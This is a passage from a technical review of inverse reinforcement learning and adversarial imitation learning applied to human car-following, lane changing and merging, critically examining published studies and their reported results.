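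Such choices affect the weights. A driver will seem to dislike braking if every sampled alternative brakes harder than the driver did, and to enjoy it if every alternative brakes more gently. If a researcher removes all the collisions, the recordings will provide no information about how much drivers mind crashing.

### What happens when a feature is missing

The choice of features matters at least as much. Suppose a driver approaching slower traffic can ease off early or brake late, and braking late saves two seconds. Her true reward is −1 for each second lost, −0.5 for each unit of hard braking, and −1 for each second spent closing fast on the car ahead.

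In light traffic, braking late adds one unit of hard braking and one second of fast closing. Its advantage is $2 - 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$, so under the exponential model she brakes late 62 per cent of the time. In dense traffic, braking late adds two units of hard braking and two seconds of fast closing. Its advantage is then $2 - 1 - 2 = -1$, so she brakes late 27 per cent of the time.

A researcher who leaves out fast closing has to explain both percentages with a weight $a$ on time and a weight $b$ on braking:

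$$2a - b = 0.5, \qquad 2a - 2b = -1$$

The solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$. The weight on time is right, but the weight on braking is three times too large. Braking and fast closing always increased together in the data, so the braking weight includes the penalty for both. These weights still fit the data perfectly, and the error appears only when the two features don't increase together, as at a red light with no car ahead.

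| Situation | Extra hard braking | Extra fast closing | Driver brakes late | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 1 | 62% | 62% |
| Dense traffic | 2 | 2 | 27% | 27% |
| Red light, no leader | 2 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

More recordings of light and dense traffic would not have helped. This problem is more ordinary than the one the non-uniqueness theorems describe, because the true reward here has only three terms, and a researcher who included all three could recover it from enough varied situations.

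### Fits to car-following

In *Car-following method based on inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicle decision-making* (2018), Gao and co-authors inferred a reward function for each driver, plotted it to analyse that driver's following strategy, and tested the method on a simulated motorway. Such a simulation can show that an automated car can follow another using the inferred reward, but not that the reward was the driver's. Zhou, Fu and Wang (2020), in *Learning the Car-following Behavior of Drivers*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that computes the reward from speed, gap and speed difference, using data from two field tests with 42 drivers.

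*A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) infers individual drivers' rewards from recordings of ordinary trips in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. It divides speeds between 18 and 43 m/s into five bands, and gaps to the car ahead of up to 120 m into five more. Each of the 25 combinations of speed and gap is a feature with its own weight in the reward. One driver's largest weight was on speeds of 28 to 33 m/s with gaps of 24 to 48 m, which Sheng and colleagues interpret as the state in which this driver is most comfortable.

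These features omit the speed difference. In the earlier braking scene, the IDM driver braked almost entirely in response to the closing speed. Under Sheng and colleagues' scheme, closing on the leader and keeping pace with it are the same state, so the different responses to them can appear in a model only as random variation in one driver's preferences.

Traffic could also explain the weights. Sheng and colleagues grouped 42 drivers into four styles by their inferred rewards. Drivers in one group "prefer" low speeds and short gaps, but they note that people usually drive this way in relatively heavy traffic. A rush-hour commuter could end up in this group without preferring either. Another driver kept a speed of 26.4 m/s, varying by only about 0.08 m/s, while the gap changed. Sheng and colleagues describe this driver as focused on a stable speed and indifferent to distance, but ordinary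 cruise control would produce the same record.

The study made one check on stability. For seven further drivers with plenty of data, it used up to ten stretches of driving to guess which of the four groups each driver belonged to, then inferred a reward from the driver's remaining stretches to see whether it fell in the same group. The best accuracy was 85.7 per cent, or six drivers out of seven. With fewer than six stretches, the guess was right for at most four drivers. This is modest evidence that a driver's style persists from trip to trip, but it doesn't show that the style comes from a reward, because a habit or a regular commute would persist just as well.

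In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He compared their inferred model with several alternatives on the same data. The recordings come from Waymo's automated cars, whose sensors also capture the vehicles around them. They extracted 264 stretches in which a human driver followed an automated car and 1,376 in which a human driver followed another human driver, each at least 15 seconds long. They sorted the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups by speed, acceleration and following distance, then trained on four-fifths of the stretches in each group.

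Their method, IQ-Learn, learns a single function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from choosing acceleration $a$ in situation $s$. The policy follows from it, because accelerations with a higher $Q$ are exponentially more likely. The reward for one step follows too:

$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the situation the driver reaches next. If easing off is worth 10 points in all, and the situation a tenth of a second later is worth 9.8, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the step itself earned about 0.3. Adversarial methods train a reward and a policy against each other, which can be unstable, whereas IQ-Learn has only one function to fit.

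Wen and colleagues tested each model by letting it drive behind the recorded lead vehicle and comparing its gap with the human driver's. The errors below are root mean square errors divided by the root mean square of the real gap. LSTM is a neural network with a memory, trained here to reproduce gaps. GAIL and AIRL are adversarial methods. The last column uses recordings of human drivers following other human drivers on Californian motorways.

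| | Non-aggressive, behind automated cars | Aggressive, behind automated cars | Behind human drivers, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.252 |
| GAIL | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.269 |
| IDM | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.288 |
| AIRL | 0.326 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| LSTM | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.398 |

At typical gaps for the non-aggressive group, IQ-Learn was off by roughly 5 m and the IDM by 6.5 m. IQ-Learn's true advantage is probably smaller, because Wen and colleagues checked the learned models on the test stretches after every training episode and kept the version with the smallest error. They calibrated the IDM's five parameters on the training stretches alone. There were only about 40 test stretches behind automated cars, so picking the best of more than a hundred versions could have noticeably lowered the learned models' measured error.

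The ranking also gives little support to the idea that finding the driver's reward makes a model accurate. AIRL infers a reward but did worse than the IDM in all three columns. GAIL came second without producing a lasting reward.

### Reading an inferred reward as a preference

Wen and colleagues plot the inferred rewards as coloured maps and treat the bright areas as what drivers prefer. At 12 to 16 m/s, non-aggressive drivers seem to prefer gaps of 22 to 28 m behind automated cars but only 14 to 20 m behind human drivers. This is plausible, though a simpler analysis found much the same. When they fitted the IDM, which contains no reward, to each stretch of driving, the drivers' time gaps and maximum accelerations also differed between following automated cars and following human drivers.

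Other parts of the maps are harder to believe. Aggressive drivers behind automated cars seem to prefer a gap of 10 to 14 m and a speed 2 to 2.5 m/s below the leader's. At 2 m/s slower than the leader, the gap grows from 10 to 14 m in two seconds, so no driver could stay in the preferred state. Drivers might pass through it when they drop back after getting too close, but then it is part of a manoeuvre rather than a goal.

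There is a mathematical reason to be cautious about all the maps. When IQ-Learn's policy matches its $Q$ function exactly, $Q(s,a)$ equals $\log\pi(a|s) + V(s)$. The inferred reward then has the same form as the formula of Cao and colleagues, in which any function of the state can replace $V$ without changing the driving. A map that compares one situation with another depends heavily on $V$. A term in IQ-Learn's training objective, rather than the drivers' behavior, selects one $V$ from those that fit the driving equally well.

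The discount factor also affects the maps. Wen and colleagues tuned it separately for the two groups of drivers behind automated cars, choosing 0.975 for the non-aggressive drivers and 0.99 for the aggressive ones. At ten steps a second, a reward five seconds away keeps 28 per cent of its weight in the non-aggressive model and 61 per cent in the aggressive one. This setting could therefore account for part of the difference between the two groups' inferred rewards.

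### Weights that change with the situation

If people have a driving reward, its weights should be roughly the same on different roads, or at least change for reasons that the features can express. Wu and colleagues fitted weights to two sets of recordings from American roundabouts. In one set, 113 cars crossed without having to respond to other traffic. In the other, 233 cars merged in front of or behind a car already in the roundabout. The features were squared differences from the speed limit, squared accelerations, squared jerk and, for merging, two measures of how close the cars would come to each other.

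| Feature | Weight when driving freely | Weight when merging |
|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Difference from speed limit | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Closest future distance | – | 0.007 |
| Difference in distance to the conflict point | – | 0.022 |

Relative to acceleration, jerk gets about fifty times less weight when merging. Wu and colleagues conclude that people pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. They may be right, but the weights could change in this way even if what drivers want stays the same. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, so the two features tend to rise together, and a fit can shift weight from one to the other while matching the data almost as well, as in the example with braking and closing. The fitting method also penalizes large weights, which tends to push some of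 them towards zero. And because Wu and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value in the dataset, the weights for the two kinds of driving may not be in the same units.

A 2020 study by Naumann and co-authors also found that the cost functions that suit different driving scenarios differ substantially, according to *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022). The finding can help an engineer choose a cost function for a particular kind of road, but it is evidence against a single short reward that explains driving everywhere.

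In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen expected the weights to vary. In each short planning cycle, their planner generates about 4,000 possible trajectories, scores each with a weighted sum of twelve features, and picks the best one that satisfies a separate set of constraints. Specialists normally tune the twelve weights by hand, but Rosbach and colleagues inferred one set for straight roads and another for bends from a human's drive.

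On separate test sections, the planner's choices with the inferred weights were on average 22 per cent closer to a human drive on straight roads than with the specialist's weights, and 4 per cent closer in bends. The comparison favoured the inferred weights in two ways. The specialist had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, not one for each type of road. The inference had also aimed for closeness to a human's path, which was the measure of success, whereas a specialist may also care about other things. The researchers moved the simulated car back to the human's position after each round of planning, so errors couldn't build up, and they recorded scenes without moving traffic. The result shows that inference can replace a tedious part of an engineer's work, but the experiment didn't test whether the twelve weights reflect anything the driver cared about.

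*Driving with Style* ends with a plan to update the reward while the car drives. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) does this with a neural network that predicts a new reward function as the surroundings change, and criticises the usual practice of using the same reward in every situation. Rosbach later presented the method in a doctoral thesis as a way to generalise across diverse situations.

That may well improve a planner, but it weakens the claim that a reward explains driving. A reward that can change freely between situations can reproduce any policy, like the earlier reward built from the IDM's own accelerations. Any regularity is then in the network that predicts the rewards, which would need its own test in situations unlike the recordings.

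Differences between drivers raise the same question. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, argue that most conventional IRL can't adequately capture how much drivers vary, and learn a distribution of rewards instead of one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like decision making for automated vehicles using driving style-guided inverse reinforcement learning*, also start from the problem that varied driving styles are hard to describe in one general form. The claim that drivers' rewards follow a distribution is still strong if each driver keeps the same reward from one road to another, but it weakens if each driver needs a new draw for every manoeuvre, because there is then little that could be called that driver's reward.

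### Putting a fitted driver back on the road

A model with a small average error can still do things no driver would do. Siebinga and colleagues at Delft University of Technology point out that a modelled car can hit a vehicle in the next lane while staying within a metre of the path the human took. They therefore first check whether a model performs the right manoeuvre, and then how closely its gaps and timing resemble a person's.

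They applied this to a reward-based driver model that Sadigh and co-authors had built into a controller for automated cars. The controller uses the model to predict how people will respond to the car's actions. The reward has four features: the squared difference from a desired speed, closeness to the centre of a lane, closeness to the edge of the road, and closeness to other vehicles. The last is a smooth function of fixed width that peaks at each vehicle, and the fit determines only how heavily the reward penalises it.

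Siebinga and colleagues took all 5,581 single lane changes to the left in 57 drone recordings of German motorways and tried to infer a separate set of weights from each lane change. The calculation failed in 2,302 cases, or 41 per cent. The main reason seems to be that fitting the driving required a weight that rewarded drivers for departing from their desired speed, which the researchers had set to each driver's highest recorded speed. The brisk driver in the linear example also needed a weight with the wrong sign.

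They used the other 3,279 fits to simulate drivers. Each driver started at the beginning of the scene its weights came from and was given the exact future motion of every other vehicle.

| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind the leader | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Even the model's successful lane changes differed from human ones. People crossed the line at an average inverse time to collision of 0.19 per second, equivalent to about five seconds, while the model crossed at 0.47 per second, or about two seconds. Simulated drivers that stayed in lane mostly tailgated, while real ones let the gap drift back and forth around a preferred value.

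Many of the collisions happen because the fitted reward puts little weight on avoiding other cars. A person moving into a busy left lane enters the penalty region around a car already there. Since the width of that region is fixed, the fit can match this behavior only by making the penalty small. The simulated driver then has no reason to change lanes, because doing so still incurs some penalty, so it stays behind the slower vehicle and runs into it.

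Siebinga and colleagues conclude that IRL made a faulty reward worse. They would have expected its features to produce badly timed lane changes if an engineer had picked the weights by hand, but with inferred weights, the features produced crashes. They recommend replacing the distance feature with one based on time to collision, because research suggests that drivers respond to it.

It is less clear what the experiment shows about human drivers, because the simulated driver looks only 0.2 seconds ahead, about 6 m of travel at the average speed in the recordings. People move into a slow left lane to get past a truck several seconds later, and no weights on these four features can make that worthwhile within 6 m. The researchers also fitted the weights as if drivers could set their speed directly, but made the simulated drivers choose accelerations. The experiment is strong evidence against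 this driver model, and against trusting an inferred reward just because it came from real data. A reward with a longer horizon and better features might do far better, though Siebinga and colleagues rightly say that it would need its own validation.

### Predicting driving in a new setting

The best argument for inferring a reward is that it should still apply when the policy changes. Wen and colleagues give this reason for choosing IRL, saying that an inferred reward can extend to situations nobody observed. They could have tested this with their data by training a simulated driver behind the recorded automated cars, using the reward inferred from people following people, and checking whether it kept the longer gaps that real drivers kept. Instead, they fitted the two settings separately and found different rewards. The separate fits can't show whether people want different things behind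 an automated car or respond to something the three inputs leave out, such as the sensors on the car's roof.

Wu and colleagues came closer. They inferred weights from merging at a roundabout and used the same weights to predict driving at merges with a different road layout. They did the same for cars driving freely. The figures are average distances in metres between the predicted and real positions.

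| | Free, familiar road | Free, new road | Merging, familiar road | Merging, new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Single best trajectory in place of samples | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Local approximation in place of samples | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neural-network reward | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

On the new roads, the error grew by only about a tenth for merging but more than tripled for free driving. The merging result is the most encouraging for a stable reward among these studies, because the weights predicted driving on roads that weren't used to choose them. The errors may look small partly because the method considers only trajectories with the same start and goal as the recorded one, and knowing where a car will end up makes its path much easier to predict.

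The test also cannot show that a reward transfers better than a policy, because all four methods infer a reward. To show that, Wu and colleagues would have needed to include a behaviour-cloned driver or a calibrated formula and check whether its errors grew faster on the new roads. The comparison does support using simple features over a neural network when data are scarce. The first three methods share the same hand-picked features, while the fourth had to learn its own from a set of recordings that the researchers considered too small for it to learn well.

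New roads are also a smaller change than a new vehicle. Different accounts of the steady driver's reward predict the same driving in the car but different driving in the loaded van, and a new roundabout layout may not separate them any better than the old one. A researcher could record the same people in both vehicles, fit a reward and a policy to the car data, and use each to predict how they drive the van. If the reward predicted the change in pedal use and the policy didn't, that would support a stable reward in a way that low error on familiar roads can't.

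### Rewards as tools for planning

Many of the people who infer rewards would say they don't need the driver's own. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) addresses how a planner should choose among candidate trajectories so that passengers and other road users feel at ease. An inferred cost function is good enough for this if it ranks the candidates sensibly, whether or not drivers have it in mind. *Driving Behavior Modeling Based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a weighted sum to car-following and lane changes, aiming to model vehicles realistically while keeping some insight into why they act as they do. An engineer can interpret a dozen weights more easily than a large policy network.

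Siebinga and colleagues accept a version of this reply. If a controller still drives safely when its model of other drivers is wrong by a certain amount, a model within that margin is good enough. But somebody has to establish the margin for each controller, and they want researchers to report how far the model departs from real behaviour even when the error is within that margin.

The reply works best when the planner will meet much the same situations as the recorded drivers, as on Rosbach and colleagues' test sections. It is weaker when a controller relies on the reward to predict how people will react to something new. Wen (2024) used an inferred model of human followers to design a cruise controller that takes account of the car behind as well as the one ahead, to benefit traffic as a whole. Drivers following that controller have a leader that behaves differently from the ones in the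 recordings, so how well the design works depends on whether the inferred rewards still predict what those drivers do.

The penalty for collisions is also hard to infer from recorded driving, which is a problem even for planning. Recorded drivers rarely crash, and under the exponential model a trajectory that scores 20 points below another is about half a billion times less likely. A fit to these recordings could therefore hardly distinguish a collision penalty of 20 from one of 2,000, although the choice determines how much risk the car will accept to save time. Several of these researchers handled collisions outside the inferred reward. Rosbach and colleagues imposed separate constraints on their planner, Wu and colleagues discarded every trajectory that hit something, and Sheng and colleagues manually added a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead.

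## Adversarial imitation of recorded drivers

An engineer who wants a car to drive as people do can train a policy to copy recorded drivers' actions, without a reward function. But the policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose the car is following another at 25 m/s, brakes slightly too late and lets the gap shrink to 10 m. If no recorded driver followed that closely at that speed, the training data don't show what to do, and the policy's output is little better than a guess. A bad guess takes the car into a still less familiar situation, where the next guess is likely to be worse.

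If a policy never recovers from such a mistake, the time it spends off course grows faster than the length of the drive. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second and has a 0.1 per cent chance of the mistake at each step. On average, it spends about 5 of the 100 steps off course in a ten-second drive, and about 19 of the 200 in a twenty-second drive. A policy that always recovered at the next step would average 0.1 steps off course in the shorter drive and 0.2 in the longer one.

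How much this matters depends on the task. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) write in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* that cloning has worked for car-following on motorways, where recordings can cover most situations a car will meet. Cloned models of general driving, which can also drift out of their lane, stay accurate for only a few seconds.

One remedy is to let the policy drive in a simulator during training, so that it encounters the results of its own mistakes. Training then requires a score for situations in which no human action was recorded. Kuefler and colleagues consider an accurate score hard to write by hand. Adversarial imitation gets the score from a classifier instead.

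### Training against a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from a complaint about inverse reinforcement learning. Many of its methods solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward, although the user often wants only a policy. Their method, known as GAIL, repeats four steps:

1. The current policy drives in a simulator, and the program stores each situation $s$ with the action $a$ that the policy took.
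2. The program trains the classifier on these pairs and on pairs from human recordings, so that its output $D(s,a)$ moves towards 1 for human driving and towards 0 for the policy's.
3. The program computes a reward for each simulated step from the classifier's output.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy a little to increase this reward.

In the notation of Kuefler and colleagues (Ho and Ermon swap the two labels), training looks for the policy and classifier that solve

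$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_{\text{human}}[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

and the reward for a step is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$. The method doesn't need many demonstrations, but it needs a lot of simulated practice. In Ho and Ermon's tests on simulated robots and similar control problems, GAIL took about as much practice as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed with the true reward.

The best possible classifier follows from one line of calculus. Leave discounting aside, and let $p_H$ be the share of human steps that consist of a particular situation and action, and $p_\pi$ the share of the policy's steps. For that pair, the classifier's output should maximise $p_H\log D + p_\pi\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative $p_H/D - p_\pi/(1-D)$ to zero gives

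$$D^* = \frac{p_H}{p_H+p_\pi}$$

Take gentle braking at a gap of 30 m, and suppose it makes up 3 in every 1,000 human steps.

| Share of the policy's steps | Classifier output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 9 in 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

If the policy brakes gently less often than people do, it receives a high reward for gentle braking, and that reward falls as its frequency approaches theirs. When the policy matches the human frequencies everywhere, the classifier outputs one half for every pair that occurs, and the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at every step. For pairs that neither people nor the policy ever produce, such as accelerating into a stopped lorry, every classifier output fits the training data equally well.

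The finished classifier is therefore useless as a driving reward. Like the constant rewards that fit any driver, it does not favor one way of driving over another. A classifier saved halfway through training distinguishes between actions, but its output reflects the faults of one half-trained policy. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that GAIL cannot be fully classified as inverse reinforcement learning.

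Substituting $D^*$ into the objective shows what the policy minimises. Apart from a constant, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\sum_{s,a} \left[p_H\log\frac{2p_H}{p_H+p_\pi} + p_\pi\log\frac{2p_\pi}{p_H+p_\pi}\right]$$

which is zero only when the two sets of frequencies are identical. This is a stricter test than matching the averages of chosen features. A classifier could immediately tell a steady headway of 1.5 seconds from one that alternates between 1 and 2 seconds.

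Ho and Ermon also proved that inferring a cost function and matching these frequencies are two forms of the same optimisation problem. In the matching form, the cost function is a set of weights, one for each situation and action, that push the policy's frequencies towards the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the argument and notes that converting one form to the other allows any cost function.

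With that freedom, a cost function can fit a driver who follows a fixed formula as easily as one who weighs consequences, so finding one is not evidence of the driver's motives. When Ho and Ermon discuss the expert's true cost function, they add "assuming it exists".

### A classifier that contains a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still be useful after training. Their method, AIRL, restricts the classifier to the form

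$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)}$$

The program can calculate $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of an action under its own policy, so it only has to learn $f$. When the policy matches the human, the output is still one half everywhere, but that now requires $e^f$ to equal $\pi(a|s)$, so $f$ is the logarithm of the human's action probabilities. If people coast 60 per cent of the time in some situation and brake gently 20 per cent of the time, $f$ is higher for coasting than for gentle braking by $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

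This is a reward, but not an informative one. It is the formula of Cao and colleagues with the free function set to zero, and it restates the driver's policy. Fu and colleagues found that policies trained on such a reward in a changed environment tended to mimic the old behaviour even where it no longer worked. They therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The $h$ terms have the form of reward shaping, so they can absorb whatever part of $f$ is shaping, and $g$ should be left with the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant under these conditions:

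- the true reward depends only on the situation, not on the action, and so does $g$;
- each action has a certain, not a random, result;
- the environment is "decomposable", as explained below;
- the demonstrator fits the maximum-entropy model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, and training reaches its optimum.

Two situations count as linked if some third situation can lead to either of them in one step. An environment is decomposable if every situation is linked to every other, directly or through a chain of links.

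Simple car-following fails this test when the situation is described by the gap and the speed difference, and the simulator updates the gap from the current speed difference before the new acceleration takes effect. The driver's action then cannot affect the next gap. Two situations with different gaps can therefore never follow from the same one, and no chain connects them.

Because of this failure, restricting $g$ to situations doesn't remove all shaping. For the linear driver without discounting, the term proportional to gap error times speed difference was pure shaping, and no recording could reveal its weight. That term depends only on the situation, so it can remain in $g$. An engineer could still use $g$ in a different vehicle, because the gap changes with the speed difference in the same way there, but $g$ would not reliably describe what the driver wants.

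The theorem's condition, decomposability, is also insufficient in general. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes decomposable environments where AIRL still can't isolate the reward, and proposes a different condition on the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities. Roughly, any function of the situation whose expected value never changes from one step to the next must be a constant.

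The best evidence that AIRL can recover a useful reward comes from an experiment much like the loaded van case. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward turned the body round and crawled with the two working legs, scoring 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The policy GAIL had learned for the healthy ant scored −59 and didn't move forward.

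Restricting the reward to depend only on the situation lowered AIRL's performance when training and testing conditions were the same. On a simulated running task, AIRL scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it. The demonstrators in all these tests were programs trained on a known reward, so there was a reward to recover, but it is an open question whether the same is true of human drivers.

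### One simulated car among recorded ones

Kuefler and colleagues applied GAIL to 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two Californian motorways. In each simulation, a policy controlled the speed and steering of one car, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. Ten times a second, the policy received 51 numbers, including distances and closing speeds along 20 beams around the car. The researchers trained two networks with GAIL and two with cloning, and one network in each pair had a memory of earlier steps. They also tested an older cloning method, a model that ignores the situation, and the IDM combined with MOBIL, a standard lane-changing rule.

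Each model ran 20 times on each of 1,000 ten-second scenes, with prediction errors measured up to five seconds ahead. For about the first two seconds, a cloned network was the most accurate. After that its errors accumulated, while the GAIL policies remained stable. Only the GAIL policies and the rule-based driver stayed on the road for long stretches. The GAIL policy with memory also came closest to the human rate of lane changes.

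The comparison with the rule-based driver, the IDM, is less informative. Kuefler and colleagues took its parameters from the simulator's emergency-braking system instead of fitting them to the recordings. Its time gap was only 0.5 seconds, compared with the 0.83 seconds fitted to the Naples driver. Although the IDM should not collide, it did so about as often as the GAIL policy with a memory. This is probably because recorded vehicles don't fully react to a car that departs from the original path, and some of them hit it. The collision rates can be used to rank the learned policies, but they don't show how safely any of them would drive among people who react.

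The GAIL policy with a memory also kept alternating between slight left and slight right turns on straight roads, which passengers would notice. The classifier may have been unable to detect this because it scored one step at a time, and the inputs left out the previous action. Human drivers make slight turns in both directions, so each step would look normal on its own. Kuefler and colleagues suggest that a hand-written penalty could remove the oscillation.

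Their set-up already contained something close to a hand-written penalty. The GAIL reward is always positive, and the simulation ended early if the car crashed, left the road or went backwards. A perfect imitator receives 0.69 points per step, so at that rate a crash with five seconds left loses about 35 points before discounting. This amount comes from the rule for ending a run and the choice of a reward formula that can't go below zero, not from the recordings.

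### From one car to a hundred

A policy that has learned to drive among recorded vehicles may fail among copies of itself. Each copy makes small errors, which force its neighbours to react to traffic that no recording contains, and the errors compound across all the cars on the road. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a multi-agent version, PS-GAIL, in which one policy controls many cars at once and each car acts on what it can observe. Training adds ten cars at a time and finishes with 100.

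As the policy trained on a single car was given control of more vehicles, its position errors rose rapidly, while those of PS-GAIL rose much more slowly. However, to share one policy and one classifier, PS-GAIL assumes that all drivers have the same reward, and that this reward depends on the driver's own action but not on the actions of others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say these assumptions don't hold on real roads, since people differ in how much they value smoothness or distance from other vehicles.

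PS-GAIL still produced too many collisions, too much driving off the road and too much hard braking. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, responded with Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL), which subtracts a written penalty from the imitation reward:

| Event | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| Collision | $R$ |
| More than 0.1 m off the road | $R$ |
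| Braking harder than 3 m/s² | $R/2$ |

If several events happen at once, only the largest penalty counts. In a second version, the penalties for leaving the road and for hard braking start small and grow as the car approaches the limit. The researchers tried values of $R$ up to 5,000 and settled on 2,000 for the first version and 1,000 for the second.

They trained on 15 minutes of traffic and tested on the next 30 minutes from the same road, simulating 100 cars for 20 seconds at a time. As expected, both versions of RAIL had fewer of the penalised events than PS-GAIL. They also stayed closer to the recorded positions and speeds. More surprisingly, the number of lane changes and the time gaps between cars were also closer to the human figures, although no penalty applied to either.

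### Why imitation needed a written penalty

The recorded drivers hardly ever crash, so a policy that matched them perfectly would hardly ever crash either. But training never reaches a perfect match, and the divergence that GAIL minimises weights each mismatch by its frequency, regardless of its consequences.

Suppose people brake gently in 30 per cent of steps and the policy does so in 25 per cent. That mismatch adds about 0.0031 to the divergence. If the policy also collides in one step out of 10,000, or about once every 17 minutes, and people never do, the collisions add about 0.00007. Correcting the gentle braking is worth some 45 times as much. (PS-GAIL and RAIL use a different measure of distance between the two sets of frequencies, but it has no term for harm either.)

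The engineers therefore had to specify that a collision is much worse than an unusual lane position. The classifier still supplies the rest of the reward, including everything about normal speeds and gaps, so RAIL isn't a return to ordinary reward design. The improvement in lane changes and time gaps suggests that the penalties worked partly by helping the policy imitate. A car that stays on the road and avoids collisions spends more of its training in situations where there is human driving to compare it with.

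The penalty for hard braking is more difficult to justify as an aid to imitation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved, under idealised conditions, that training with penalties still converges, but that the policy cannot reproduce any human behaviour the penalties exclude. They argue that recorded drivers normally satisfy the constraints, such as staying on the road, but people sometimes brake hard. In the earlier experiment with a single car, the best GAIL policy differed from the human data because it braked hard too rarely.

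The sizes of the penalties would also fail the kind of check that Knox and colleagues applied to published rewards. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that they penalise hard braking less than the other events, which is true of a single step. But one second of hard braking lasts ten steps, and with $R$ at 2,000 the penalties add up to 10,000 points. If a collision is penalised 2,000 points once and ends the run, the written part of the reward is higher for hitting the car ahead than for braking hard for a second to avoid it. The imitation part may well outweigh this in practice, and the trained cars did collide less. Still, the researchers chose $R$ by trying values and watching the results, and the problem could appear on another road or in a longer run.

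### Imitating drivers who maximise nothing

Basic GAIL also tends to lose drivers' individual styles. In one study, simulated cars drove around an oval track using the IDM and MOBIL driver models. Each car had one of four sets of parameters, which made it aggressive, passive, fast but with long gaps, or slow but with short gaps. GAIL reproduced these differences for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average driver. An extension, Burn-InfoGAIL, first inferred a car's style from a stretch of its earlier driving, and had the lowest errors over 30 seconds.

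Adversarial imitation could copy the cars on the track even though they followed the IDM, which doesn't maximise anything. Its success with human drivers is therefore no evidence that people have a driving reward. Failure wouldn't be evidence against one either, because a classifier can miss a difference or a simulator can be unrealistic whether or not the drivers are maximising a reward.

### Adversarial imitation in 2025

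Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving*, used AIRL on more varied traffic than that of the Californian motorways. Their recordings cover 36,279 vehicles at 11 locations, including roundabouts, merges and junctions without traffic lights. In the tests, the learned policy controlled every vehicle in a scene for ten seconds. The reported results are averages over seven training runs.

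| | Cloning | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Typical position error after 10 s | 14.35 m | 13.63 m |
| Vehicles that collided | 10.61% | 0.65% |
| Vehicles that left the track | 5.88% | 0.23% |

The two methods had similar average position errors, but the cloned cars collided about 16 times as often. Siebinga and colleagues had warned of a related problem, that a model with a small average error can still behave in ways no driver would.

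This result required a hand-made correction. The AIRL reward is usually negative during training, because the classifier can usually tell which driving is simulated. A car that leaves the track ends its run and stops losing points, so the simulated cars learned to leave immediately. Konstantinidis and colleagues solved the problem by adding 5 points to the reward at every step. With their discount factor of 0.95, the added points are worth about 92 over a full run of 50 steps, and a car that drives off the track at the start forfeits them all.

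They write that the constant promotes survival without changing the optimal behaviour with respect to the classifier. That would be true if every run lasted equally long, but then the cars would have gained nothing by leaving the track. When runs can end early, the constant acts as a crash penalty whose size an engineer chose. Cars that complete their route also leave the simulation, so the constant rewards them for arriving late unless the training program treats them differently from cars that crash.

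The AIRL policy's low collision rate therefore comes from a combination of imitation, practice in a simulator and a bonus for staying in the simulation, whereas the cloned policy had only the recordings. The comparison is good evidence for training in simulation, but it doesn't show how much the AIRL policy learned from human drivers and how much it learned from the bonus.

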